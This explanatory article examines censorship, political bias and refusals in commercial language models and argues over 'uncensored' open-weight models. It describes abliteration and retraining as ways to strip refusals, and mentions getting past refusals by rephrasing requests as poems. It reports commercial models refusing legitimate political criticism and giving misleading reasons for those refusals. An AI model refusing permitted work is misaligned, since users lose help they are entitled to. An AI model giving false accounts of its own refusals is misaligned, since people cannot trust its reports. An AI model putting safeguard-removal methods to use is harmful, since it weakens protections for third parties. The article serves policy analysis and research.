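# Censorship and bias in commercial language models, and whether uncensored models reduce manipulation or add new risks

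## How a model's answers are shaped, and what an uncensored model is

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to these models as chat assistants. They choose the text a model learns from, train it to decline some requests and can change its behaviour after release. Critics call some of this censorship, and some recommend "uncensored" models instead, which run on a person's own computer and rarely decline requests.

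The argument matters more as people use chatbots to look things up. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a survey of six countries in which the share of respondents using generative AI weekly rose from 18% to 34% in a year, and finding information was the most common purpose. Whether an uncensored model would serve these people better depends on which stage of a model's development introduces the bias or censorship, so it helps to follow one question through the whole process.

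### From web page to answer

Both the answer to "What is Taiwan's political status?" and the wording of the question are sensitive. The People's Republic of China claims the island, but Taiwan has its own elected government, and the formal name of its state is the Republic of China. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), a study by a member of Taiwan's parliament who also teaches at a university there, argues that using "China" as a name for the People's Republic takes a side before any model answers.

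**Collected text.** Developers gather most of their text from the public web, so publishers and governments shape it before developers collect it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched a large public collection of web text for pages from state media, a term that covers both the BBC and Russia's RT. Among the English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. (An older classification of the outlets gives a rise from 33% to 82%.) The last jump occurred largely because independent outlets began to block the programs that collect web pages, while the controlled outlets mostly did not. State media, controlled and independent together, make up only about 0.2% of all the English pages, but official wording also spreads when other sites copy it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026),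 in *State media control influences large language models*, searched an open Chinese-language training collection for text scripted or selected by the Chinese state. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

**Data filtering.** Next the developer discards part of the collection. Much of this is routine removal of duplicates, private details and pornography. A crude method counts "dirty words" on a page, and a subtler one uses a small trained model to score pages for quality. Ball and Hackemann point out that the same tools can remove a historical event or a viewpoint. They regard this as the deepest form of control, because a model cannot produce information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the conversation supplies it.

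Some developers openly filter training data for political content. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter out Russian state propaganda. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views and so leaves the Russian-language web lopsided. China has put its filter into a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Under the standard, a company may not train on a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes undermining national unity and would presumably cover an essay advocating Taiwanese independence.

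Users of most commercial models can see almost none of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. As of March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no such summary from any leading developer, though several small open-source teams had published one.

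**Pretraining** is the first and longest stage of training. The program adjusts its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the rest of a text well. The result is a base model, which has not been trained to be polite or follow rules. It continues any text it receives the way similar texts usually continue, so a question about Taiwan might produce text resembling a Beijing press release or a Taipei newspaper, depending on the question's language and phrasing.

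The developer chooses the mix of training text, which affects the model's answers. Waight and colleagues further pretrained copies of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had made public, and asked each copy "Is China an autocracy?" The unaltered model answered yes, as did a copy with extra training on general Chinese web text. A copy trained on ordinary Chinese state-controlled news called the country a hybrid. The copy trained on news that the government had scripted rejected the description and cited the "people's democracy". A user who saw only that last answer would find it fluent and could not tell from it what text had shaped it.

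In **post-training**, the company turns the base model into an assistant. People write sample answers, rate the model's attempts or write principles, and further training adjusts the weights to favor the answers they prefer. Refusals and the assistant's tone come mostly from this stage. The company picks the raters and writes their instructions. Some companies publish their principles, but the ratings and examples usually stay private.

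In China the state also shapes how models answer. The national standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that try to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. Its assessment guide calls for at least 500 test questions of each type, and those the model should answer include questions about China's system, image and history. A Chinese company therefore cannot safely have its model refuse every sensitive question. If a question about Taiwan's status counts as ordinary, the model has to answer it, and the answer must not undermine national unity.

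When a user types a question, the operator's software adds a system prompt before it, which is a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The operator can easily rewrite these instructions, and the change applies at once, but its results are hard to control precisely. According to Ball and Hackemann, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to promote claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, apparently after a change to its system prompt. Another edit, which told Grok to be more "politically incorrect", set off antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler.

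If the assistant searches the web, the pages it finds enter at the same point. When Li and colleagues gave models state-media articles about territorial disputes, the models' answers moved toward the claims of the country whose media had published the articles.

**Filters on the output.** Finally, separate software may check the finished answer against keyword lists or with a trained classifier, and block it. Users occasionally see this happen. Ball and Hackemann recount how *Financial Times* journalists watched Yi-large, a Chinese model, produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. More often, the user gets a polite apology and cannot tell whether it came from the weights, the system prompt or a filter.

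### Refusal, bias and manipulation

People use "censorship" for at least three complaints about a model's answer, and researchers disagree on how to divide them. Ball and Hackemann reserve the word for making information inaccessible and treat distortion as a separate danger. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, use it to mean restrictions that a government orders and companies carry out, and they count refusals, short answers and completely wrong answers as signs of it. Where possible, it is clearer to describe what the model did than to call it censorship.

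Refusal means the model declines to do what the user asked. In *R1dacted*, for example, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, and it replied that it could not answer.

Political bias is a systematic tendency to favour one side of a contested question. When the same researchers asked R1 for the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it did not refuse but returned a paragraph of official prose calling the island an "inalienable part of China's sacred territory". Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored and that other leading models did not treat as unsafe. Of these, 97.3% drew a stock pro-government answer like this one and only 2.7% drew an open refusal, so counting refusals would miss nearly all of R1's censorship.

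Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs or choices that is hidden from them or bypasses their judgement. The Grok episode fits this definition because users who had asked about something else received a political message, and they could not read the instruction behind it. Bias is a property of the answers, so a tester can find it by collecting enough of them. Establishing manipulation also requires knowing what the user could have noticed and, often, what the operator intended.

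Refusal, political bias and manipulation can each occur without the other two. A bank's chatbot that turns away every political question refuses openly and without favouring any side. The chatbot that China's internet regulator announced in 2024 is biased by design, because it was built to follow Xi Jinping's political philosophy, but nobody who has read the announcement is deceived about that. An assistant could manipulate without refusing or being politically biased if it answered every question accurately and evenly but followed a hidden instruction to exploit the user's loneliness to keep a subscription running.

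Some cases are hard to classify. Pan and Xu report that a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That might be suppression or an ordinary model error; the non-Chinese models in the same study gave completely wrong answers to 6% to 10% of the questions. A slant that a Western company's model picks up from state-scripted web text is also hard to classify. Ball and Hackemann's definition of manipulation involves somebody's advantage, and the company had no such aim. Waight and colleagues argue, in effect, that a government still benefits because readers see its message without its source. It is safer to call an inherited slant bias unless there is evidence that somebody planted it or is exploiting it.

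### What a downloaded model keeps

Most commercial models run on the company's servers, and the user only sends and receives text. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others, have released such models. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* explains that these models work without an internet connection and that the developer cannot monitor what people ask them.

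Running a model this way removes its outer layers, including the company's output filters and its system prompt, which the user can replace. The company can no longer log the conversation. It also can't change the user's copy of the model, which protects the user from unannounced changes for the worse but means that mistakes remain until the user downloads a newer version.

The weights stay the same, though, and they still carry the effects of the choice of text, the filtering, pretraining and post-training. R1 is the standard example. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how server-side filters in DeepSeek's own app interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. Naseh and colleagues ran a downloaded copy, which has no such filters, so both the Tiananmen refusal and the Taiwan script quoted above came from the weights. Lin adds that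 when a company keeps a model on its own servers, outsiders cannot observe which effects come from the weights and which come from the filter.

A company can still control a model that runs on a user's own device. The Chinese standard has a section on services that companies install on phones and computers. These services must keep a keyword filter, update it whenever the device goes online, and retain safety logs that the system can upload or export. These controls may apply to someone who buys a phone with a built-in assistant, but not to someone who downloads bare weights and runs them with independent software.

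### Two ways to make a model uncensored

An ordinary open-weight model refuses some requests because its developer trained it to. An uncensored model is one that somebody has altered so that it seldom refuses. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey that counted 3,471 such models on the sharing site Hugging Face, defines uncensoring as targeting the refusal behaviour in a model's weights rather than any external filter. Some of these models are made by blending an uncensored model with another one, but the refusals are first removed in one of two ways.

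One method is retraining, in which somebody continues the training on examples where the assistant complies, leaving out the refusals. This second round of post-training adds training text, which can be informative. Lin mentions versions of R1 that independent groups retrained on factual answers to previously suppressed questions. The added text can also carry the retrainer's slant, and the user has to trust that person's choices much as they trusted the company's.

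The other way is abliteration, a direct edit to the weights. It rests on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single pattern, or direction, in the model's internal activity. Suppressing that direction stops the model from refusing, or nearly so. The edit gives the model no new examples, documents or corrections; it "removes or damps one direction; it adds no data" (Ko). *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) found that the edit also changed behaviour on tasks that involved no refusals.

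Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it doesn't add a separate layer that either operation could remove. The base model wasn't neutral either, since it reflects the norms and gaps of its training text. Lin lists the idea that either operation strips corporate caution from a neutral model among the common misconceptions about language models. A refusal can still hide something the model is able to say. If pretraining included good accounts of the Tiananmen killings and post-training only taught the model to decline the subject, then suppressing refusal can bring those accounts out.

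Abliteration cannot supply accounts that were never in the training text. Where the model already answers, as R1 does on Taiwan, there was no refusal to remove, and the edited model's answers must still come from the text and training it had before the edit.

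## Three views of uncensored models

Whether anyone should use an uncensored model depends on how it works and also on values, such as how much freedom users should have and what they owe to other people. Some people think users should have models that do not refuse. Others defend refusals as protection for people outside the conversation. A third group accepts that commercial models have hidden biases and wants the companies to disclose and correct them. Many people hold parts of more than one view.

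### Users should have models that do not refuse

The best-known argument for uncensored models is Eric Hartford's *Uncensored Models* (2023), which explains why he had been releasing altered versions of open-weight chat models. Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, told 404 Media that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had paid for the computing behind Dolphin, one of his projects. By "alignment" he means the limits and values a developer trains into a model, including its refusals.

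Many open-weight chat models of that time were trained on ChatGPT's answers, so they picked up its refusals and opinions. OpenAI did not explain its choices, but Hartford judged from the answers that ChatGPT followed American popular culture and law and had a "liberal and progressive political bias". He offered no measurements, though he did give an example of an inherited refusal from one model's training text. In it, the user plays a spy who has to hide a short message in the last letters of some quotations about success, and the sample answer declines to help with espionage. A model that learns from enough answers like this will refuse harmless word games.

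Hartford mainly argues that because values differ between countries and between factions within them, Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each "deserve their model". He wants "composable alignment", where each group adds its own values to a model, which requires a starting model without somebody else's values. He also lists legitimate uses that refusals block: novels with cruel characters, erotic role-play, and curiosity about dangerous subjects, since wanting to know how something is done is different from doing it. Finally, he thinks an AI on his own computer should do what he wants, as his toaster, car and knife do: "I do not want it arguing with me."

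This amounts to a modest argument, which makes no claim about how accurate uncensored models are:

1. Commercial models, and models that learn from their answers, refuse many requests that are legal and harmless. (Factual)
2. People reasonably disagree about what a model should say, and no company has the standing to decide this for everyone. (Value)
3. Adults may use their own tools as they see fit, and they are responsible for what they do with them. (Value)
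4. A model on a person's own computer is a tool in the same sense as a knife or a car. (Partly factual, partly value)

So adults should be able to obtain and run models that do not refuse.

Someone could accept all of this and still think that uncensored models are more biased than commercial ones. The conclusion also allows other models to refuse requests. Hartford thinks OpenAI's alignment is "actually pretty good" for general purposes and that popular public chatbots should resist dangerous questions, but he wants an alternative to them.

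The comparison with a knife is the weakest step. It works well for responsibility, because the user chooses what to do with either one. But a model, unlike a knife, can supply knowledge that its user lacks.

Some people have practical reasons for wanting fewer refusals. In May 2026, a user on Google's developer forum complained that the company's filters were blocking literal translations of fiction. Translators don't invent the scenes in the original and can't leave them out. Refusals cause a similar problem in security work. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in catching bad actors. Someone testing a bank's defences against fraudulent emails has to write a convincing one, which means giving the model the same request a thief would.

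Businesses have other complaints. Ollama's *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition* describes a model developed jointly by Dolphin and Venice.ai, a company that sells access to uncensored models. According to the description, commercial providers control the system prompt, sometimes change models without notice, can see every query, and impose one alignment on all applications. Only the last is a reason to remove refusals, because a business can avoid the other three by running an ordinary open-weight model on its own computers.

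### Venice and the separation of mind and state

Venice has turned this view into a large business. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees and a partner founded it in 2024, and by July 2026 it reported more than 3.5 million registered users and a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026).

Voorhees makes a broader political argument than Hartford does. In an interview with Chris (2025) in *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*, he placed Venice in a long history of taking basic institutions away from central powers. People separated church from state, then used encryption to protect language from the state and Bitcoin to protect money from it. He now wants a "separation of mind and state", with no monopoly over machine intelligence.

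He also rejects the idea that a company should balance free speech against ethics. In his view, speech between a person and a machine cannot be unethical "because there is no victim". He accepts that bad actors may later use what a model wrote, but he thinks this is no more reason to limit the model than to limit a pencil. Asked about unchecked misinformation, he replied, "checked by whom?" He believes truth emerges when ideas compete freely.

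"There is no victim" is mostly a moral claim, although it sounds factual. Voorhees and his critics can agree that a model's answer helped someone commit fraud and still disagree about whether the model's supplier shares the blame. His point about competition is also harder to apply to a single chatbot than to a public debate, because a person who asks one model gets one answer and has to look elsewhere for competing ones.

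Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that automates abliteration, worries more about concentrated power. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". Someone could find this persuasive and still accept that uncensored models do some harm.

In practice, Venice is less absolute about free speech than its founder, Voorhees. In the 2025 interview, he said that he did not care to address people concerned about safety at the expense of free speech. A year later, SiliconANGLE reported that the company concedes its lighter guardrails raise questions about misuse, and that it builds in some safeguards against illegal activity. Venice also resells other companies' models with their limits in place. Jack's *Why are my videos being blocked?*, on Venice's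 help site, tells customers that the makers of the video generators Sora and Veo set strict content policies that Venice does not control.

Venice customers don't necessarily run anything at home either. Venice sends their requests to rented computers. In describing its privacy system, the company acknowledges that a computer's operator can see the text of a conversation, though not the customer's identity or full history. This may be much more private than an ordinary chatbot account, but the customer still relies on a company to choose the models and keep its promises.

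### The stronger claim that uncensored models are neutral

Some advocates go further and claim that uncensored models are free of bias. In *The Future of AI*, a conference talk she gave as Venice's chief operating officer, Teana Baker-Taylor (2024) said that open-source, uncensored and decentralised AI is "impervious to political fancy and ideology". Under the heading "Unbiased AI", Venice tells visitors that content restrictions and ideological biases make AI "less intelligent" and its answers less accurate and complete. In his launch essay, which Axios (2024) quoted, Voorhees asked whether users of the leading apps were talking to AI or to "a multi-billion dollar bias simulator". On Unchained, a cryptocurrency podcast, he and Baker-Taylor gave the example of chatbots that refused to create images of white people.

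This argument assumes that commercial models are politically biased, that the bias comes mainly from rules the company adds, and that removing the refusals also removes the bias. All three are factual claims, so tests can show whether the conclusion is right. If the tests show that a premise is false, an appeal to freedom does not make the conclusion true.

The claim has some basis, since removing a refusal can bring out facts the model had already learned. But in its description, Venice treats restrictions and ideological biases as one problem, and removing a model's refusals can leave its biases in place. Open weights don't prevent ideological bias either, as DeepSeek-R1's answer on Taiwan shows.

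The claim of neutrality is also hard to reconcile with Hartford's best argument, that each group should have a model with its own values because he thinks there is no single correct alignment. Those models would be slanted by design. Yet he also tried to remove "biased answers" from the training text, along with the refusals. A reader commented that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but asked how Hartford would recognise a biased answer, and whether he would simply be adding his own bias in another direction. Hartford does not answer this in the essay. He also hopes for an "unaligned" starting model, but even a base model is not neutral.

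Uncensored models have since reached a wider public. In October 2026 the YouTuber PewDiePie unveiled Ajax, an "uncensored" model for home computers. Downing (2026), in *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, reported that he said OpenAI had banned him twice over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If Hartford is right about how open-weight models inherited ChatGPT's habits, distillation could also transfer a commercial model's opinions to an uncensored one, even if it does not transfer the refusals.

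### Refusals protect people outside the conversation

Hartford and Voorhees treat a conversation with a model as mostly the user's own business, while defenders of refusals think first about the people the user might hurt.

Terrorism researchers worry that uncensored models could encourage violent users as well as give them information. Samuel Hunter is a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a user's violent plan with bubbly enthusiasm. He fears the effect on someone with no other social connections.

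Weidmann, by contrast, compares AI to a search engine, which criminals also use. This comparison leaves out Hunter's concern. With a search engine, the user has to find, understand and combine the pages. A chatbot can do that work, answer follow-up questions and praise the user's plan. Each reply may add little to what was already available, but a long conversation can add up to much more. But an angry person can also find encouragement in online forums, so chatbots should be compared with everything else that person could find.

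Uncensored models could help their users harm other people through crime or political deception. Alice's researchers found a cybercrime forum where a user wanted an AI model's help with scam calls and another user recommended abliteration software. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj tested altered models on unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation, which harms the voters who read it. An uncensored model might therefore free its user from a company's influence while helping that user manipulate others.

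A company that keeps a model on its own servers also keeps control after release, because it can close an account, change the model or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall or monitor the copies. Sharing sites can delete an altered model, but Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his software available if they do. Hartford and Voorhees would count much of this as an advantage, since nobody can spy on the user or take the model away.

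The case for refusals can be set out as follows:

1. Some answers help a user harm other people, beyond what that user could have done anyway. (Factual)
2. Refusals prevent or delay a worthwhile share of this harm. (Factual)
3. Nobody can recall an open-weight model or supervise its use after release. (Factual)
4. Removing refusals does not make a model more accurate, so honest users gain only where a refusal was in their way. (Factual)
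5. Protecting possible victims is worth some inconvenience to honest users. (Value)

So developers should keep refusals, and those who release open-weight models should make the refusals hard to remove.

The premise about recall is the hardest to dispute. The premise about accuracy holds for abliteration but is weaker for retraining, which can add correct information as well as reduce refusals. Where the original model refused questions it could have answered correctly, honest users may gain a great deal from either method.

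Refusals do not always prevent harm. People have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite their guardrails, NPR notes, and users can sometimes get around a refusal by rephrasing a request as a poem. If commercial refusals fail often, removing them from another model adds less harm than it first seems. Defenders of refusals could reply that they still stop most people, even if determined users can get past them, and that the company behind a chatbot can improve them.

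Many defenders also admit that the inconvenience is real. Schwartz said that people can use open models "for great things and terrible things", and Hunter thinks police might use a modified model to simulate possible attacks. An obvious compromise is to give unrestricted models only to approved professionals. Weidmann's warning about power is aimed at this kind of arrangement, because somebody has to approve users, and a novelist or an independent researcher may not qualify.

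Another concern, raised in the International AI Safety Report commissioned by the British government, is that features useful in medicine or research can also serve harmful purposes, and that these uses can be hard to tell apart once a model's weights are public. This makes some safety researchers more interested in leaving dangerous material out of the training text, so that an altered model has less to reveal. Early research on biological weapons suggests that this can help. But Ball and Hackemann regard this method as the deepest form of control over information, so people who want safer open models may end up favouring the method that critics of censorship fear most.

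American lawmakers have begun to take an interest in uncensored models. After a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026, Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman, said that such software was readily available on "kind of the black market", though NPR pointed out that the sites hosting it are not black markets.

### Companies should disclose and correct their biases

Nicolas Suzor, in *An Export We Don't Want*, shares some of Voorhees's concern about control over speech but reaches a different conclusion. Suzor is a member of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about users' posts. The Board found that ten commercial models were more than twice as likely to refuse to write criticism of repressive governments as of freer ones.

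Suzor fears that this amounts to "censorship-by-proxy", in which a repressive country's laws limit what people elsewhere can easily write. The Board's report gives the example of people in Brisbane, Australia, who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. Their protest is legal where they live, but a chatbot may be less likely to help them with a flyer.

He does not accuse the companies of doing this deliberately. The Board doesn't know the cause, and he thinks inadequate checking might explain many of the results. This is partly why he asks for disclosure. An outsider cannot find the cause by asking the chatbot, because the models in the Board's tests gave confident but misleading reasons for their refusals. Some cited a rule against criticising any world leader, then criticised other leaders when asked. Only the company can explain how it trained and tested the model, and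 whether a law or a government's request affected the answers.

Correcting commercial models also has a practical advantage over replacing them. Suzor notes that governments, companies and international organisations increasingly build their own products on these models. Someone who installs an uncensored model at home will still encounter the commercial ones at work, in public services and in what other people write. Correcting a widely used model would help everyone exposed to it, including those who don't know it is biased.

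Suzor's argument depends on the factual premises that commercial models distort or withhold answers in ways users cannot easily see, and that disclosure, testing and outside pressure can change this. It also depends on the value premise that people are entitled to criticise any government on equal terms, and to know when somebody has limited the help they get. He concludes that companies should be open about how they train and test their models, check them more carefully for effects on human rights, and accept ongoing assessment by independent experts.

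Unlike Hartford's view, this one requires a standard for what a corrected model would do. For political criticism, equal treatment is a fairly simple standard. A model that will write a limerick about the British prime minister should also write one about Xi Jinping. A corrected answer about abortion or taxation is much harder to define, and a company that tries to write one will again be making choices for its users.

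Some people who want disclosure do not want a government to decide which answers are biased. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the Board's report with a proposed policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission opened for public comment in July 2026. The statement concerns companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert objects that all but one of the Commission's examples are hypothetical, and that the Commission relies on an "amorphous" idea of what consumers reasonably expect. He thinks the Board, which had data, found a more real problem.

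His criticism raises a wider problem with government remedies. To enforce a rule against ideological distortion, officials would have to decide which answers are distorted, which would give them some of the influence over political speech that the rule was supposed to prevent. The Board's recommendations, which Calvert reports with approval, rely more on openness. Companies would publish how they respond to governments' requests to change a model's output, so that readers could judge those requests for themselves. This is one possible answer to Voorhees's question about who does the checking, though he would probably still object to leaving the companies in charge.

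Disclosure has limits too. It depends largely on companies that have so far disclosed little about their models. It also doesn't help a novelist who knows why the chatbot refused but disagrees with the rule, and explaining refusals better will not satisfy someone who wants a model to obey its owner.

### The factual questions

Evidence cannot settle all of this disagreement. If Voorhees is right that speech with a machine can never be unethical, no misuse statistic counts against it. But most of the arguments also rely on claims researchers can test, and the following six matter most.

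1. Do commercial models withhold legitimate answers and tilt political ones? Hartford and Suzor both need this to be true. Defenders of refusals do not need it to be false, because a refusal can protect one person and frustrate another. If such failures are rare, however, the case for uncensored models depends mostly on ownership and privacy.

2. Where does the tilt enter? The claim that uncensored models are neutral requires most of it to come from rules that somebody can remove. If it comes mainly from the source text, disclosure of the company's rules will miss much of it too.

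3. Does removing refusals remove the tilt? To find out, researchers have to compare the same model before and after the edit, on political questions that it was already willing to answer.

4. Are users of uncensored models steered less? Running a model at home shuts out the company's later changes but not the influence of whoever trained or altered it, and the user may trust the model more because of the word "uncensored".

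5. How much harm do these models add? The relevant figure is the marginal risk, beyond what people could already do with search engines, other people's help and commercial chatbots whose refusals fail. The number of dangerous requests that a model answers does not give this figure by itself.

6. Do gentler remedies work? Companies might be able to reduce hidden bias and needless refusals while keeping the refusals that protect other people. If they can, many writers and security professionals would have less reason to look for an uncensored model. If companies disclose little and correct less, Hartford's case for having an alternative becomes stronger, even for people who dislike the risks.

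## Do commercial models refuse legitimate requests?

Some commercial models refuse legitimate requests, and how often depends heavily on the model and the subject. The main evidence on political speech is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the study that Suzor's worry about censorship-by-proxy is based on.

### Flyers and limericks about ten countries

In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with seven kinds of request. Two asked for political criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The other two asked the model to justify violence against the target or to make a joke of it.

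The targets came from ten countries. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws against criticising those in power and enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each country the Board chose a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. It repeated every request five times, which produced 13,524 answers. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address. The Board switched off the extra safety filters of the cloud services that hosted the models, so those filters can't explain the results.

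On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for critical flyers and limericks about the permissive countries and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. (A flyer that praised its target counted as a refusal.) Calvert picks out the figure for China, which was 45%. The averages hide large differences between models, as these figures for eight of the ten show:

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
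|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

Claude Opus 4 often refused requests about both groups of countries, including almost half of those about Chile, Japan, the UK and the US. GPT-5.2 refused fairly often, at similar rates for both groups. If Google had decided to shield foreign rulers from criticism, both Gemini models would probably do so.

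The answers contain many of the misleading reasons mentioned earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 (the Board's short name for version 4.5) refused four of five flyers against Turkey's President Erdogan, and once gave as its reason a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, while refusing every flyer against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. In its reasoning about the Thai and Cambodian kings, Gemini 3 Pro nearly always mentioned laws against insulting a monarch, which do not bind someone in Australia. A model generates its explanation for a refusal in the same way as any other text, so the explanation may be unrelated to the cause.

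The refusals also only loosely matched the countries' laws. Taiwan protects political speech well, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive countries. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer criticizing Erdogan, although Turkey punishes such criticism. The models may have learned to treat some places as sensitive regardless of their laws, but ten countries are too few to tell.

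The flyer refusals are also harder to interpret because the request sets the protest in the country concerned. Someone caught with the flyer in Bangkok or Beijing could be in serious trouble. This danger came up in several refusals, and a cautious human might hesitate too. The Board did not test the earlier example of a protest in Brisbane. The limericks are better evidence here, because writing a rude verse about Xi Jinping doesn't involve sending anyone to a protest. Most models refused the limericks less often than the flyers.

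The models declined 41% of the opinion questions, by contrast, for both groups of countries, but the rate varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash usually would not give a verdict, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost always did. When the models did answer, they were more likely to support a government if the country was permissive. But they were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government. Concern for the user explains part of this, since the reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 such answers about restrictive countries, compared with 12% of the 145 about permissive ones. A few models that rarely refused account for most of both effects. For instance, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers about China were favourable.

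Nearly all the models refused most of the requests involving violence, at about the same rate for both groups of countries. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, the two that never refused political criticism, had the lowest refusal rates, at 72% and 73%. So a user who picks a model for its openness to political satire may get one that also refuses fewer requests involving violence.

The Board describes its test as deliberately limited. It tried one wording of each request, in one language, and did not test the chat apps that most people use. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, it estimates that the odds of refusing political criticism were about nine times higher for restrictive countries, with a margin of error from about three to 27 times.

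Some readers will distrust the Board because Meta funds it, through a trust that Meta does not control. Meta had no role in the study, and its Llama model did badly, so there is little sign of favouritism. The Board does have its own stake, though. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the Board wants to extend its work to AI companies, and that no company besides Meta has publicly shown interest.

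The companies have offered no real defence. Several did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked them about the study (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). A month later, Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*).

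Models newer than those the Board tested behave similarly. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested models on requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government between versions. Four American models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. They refused 15% of requests for help with organising other people and almost none for help with expressing an opinion. This fits the Board's finding that models were more likely to refuse to write flyers than limericks.

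### What Chinese models withhold

In the same experiment, four models from Chinese companies refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, one of the four, gave Liu and colleagues a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when they moved the petition to a Chinese city, it declined and pointed them to official channels.

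Chinese law gives companies a strong reason to build models like this. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. Pan and Xu cite official figures showing that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. The internet regulator also checks models after they are registered. During a 2025 campaign, it reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

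Pan and Xu collected 145 questions about Chinese politics and asked each one in 100 separate conversations. They drew the subjects from human rights reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time, and an uncensored version of Llama 2 had the highest rate among them. Pan and Xu identified refusals by stock phrases that included "I do not know", so a few of the refusals may have reflected a lack of information.

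The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. One answer about internet censorship described the government as managing the internet lawfully and keeping it clean, but omitted the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. Another answer, to a question about Wei Jingsheng, a well-known democracy activist, disputed that he was one. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, at least twice the rate of any American model in the comparison.

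The restrictions can affect subjects that aren't obviously political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

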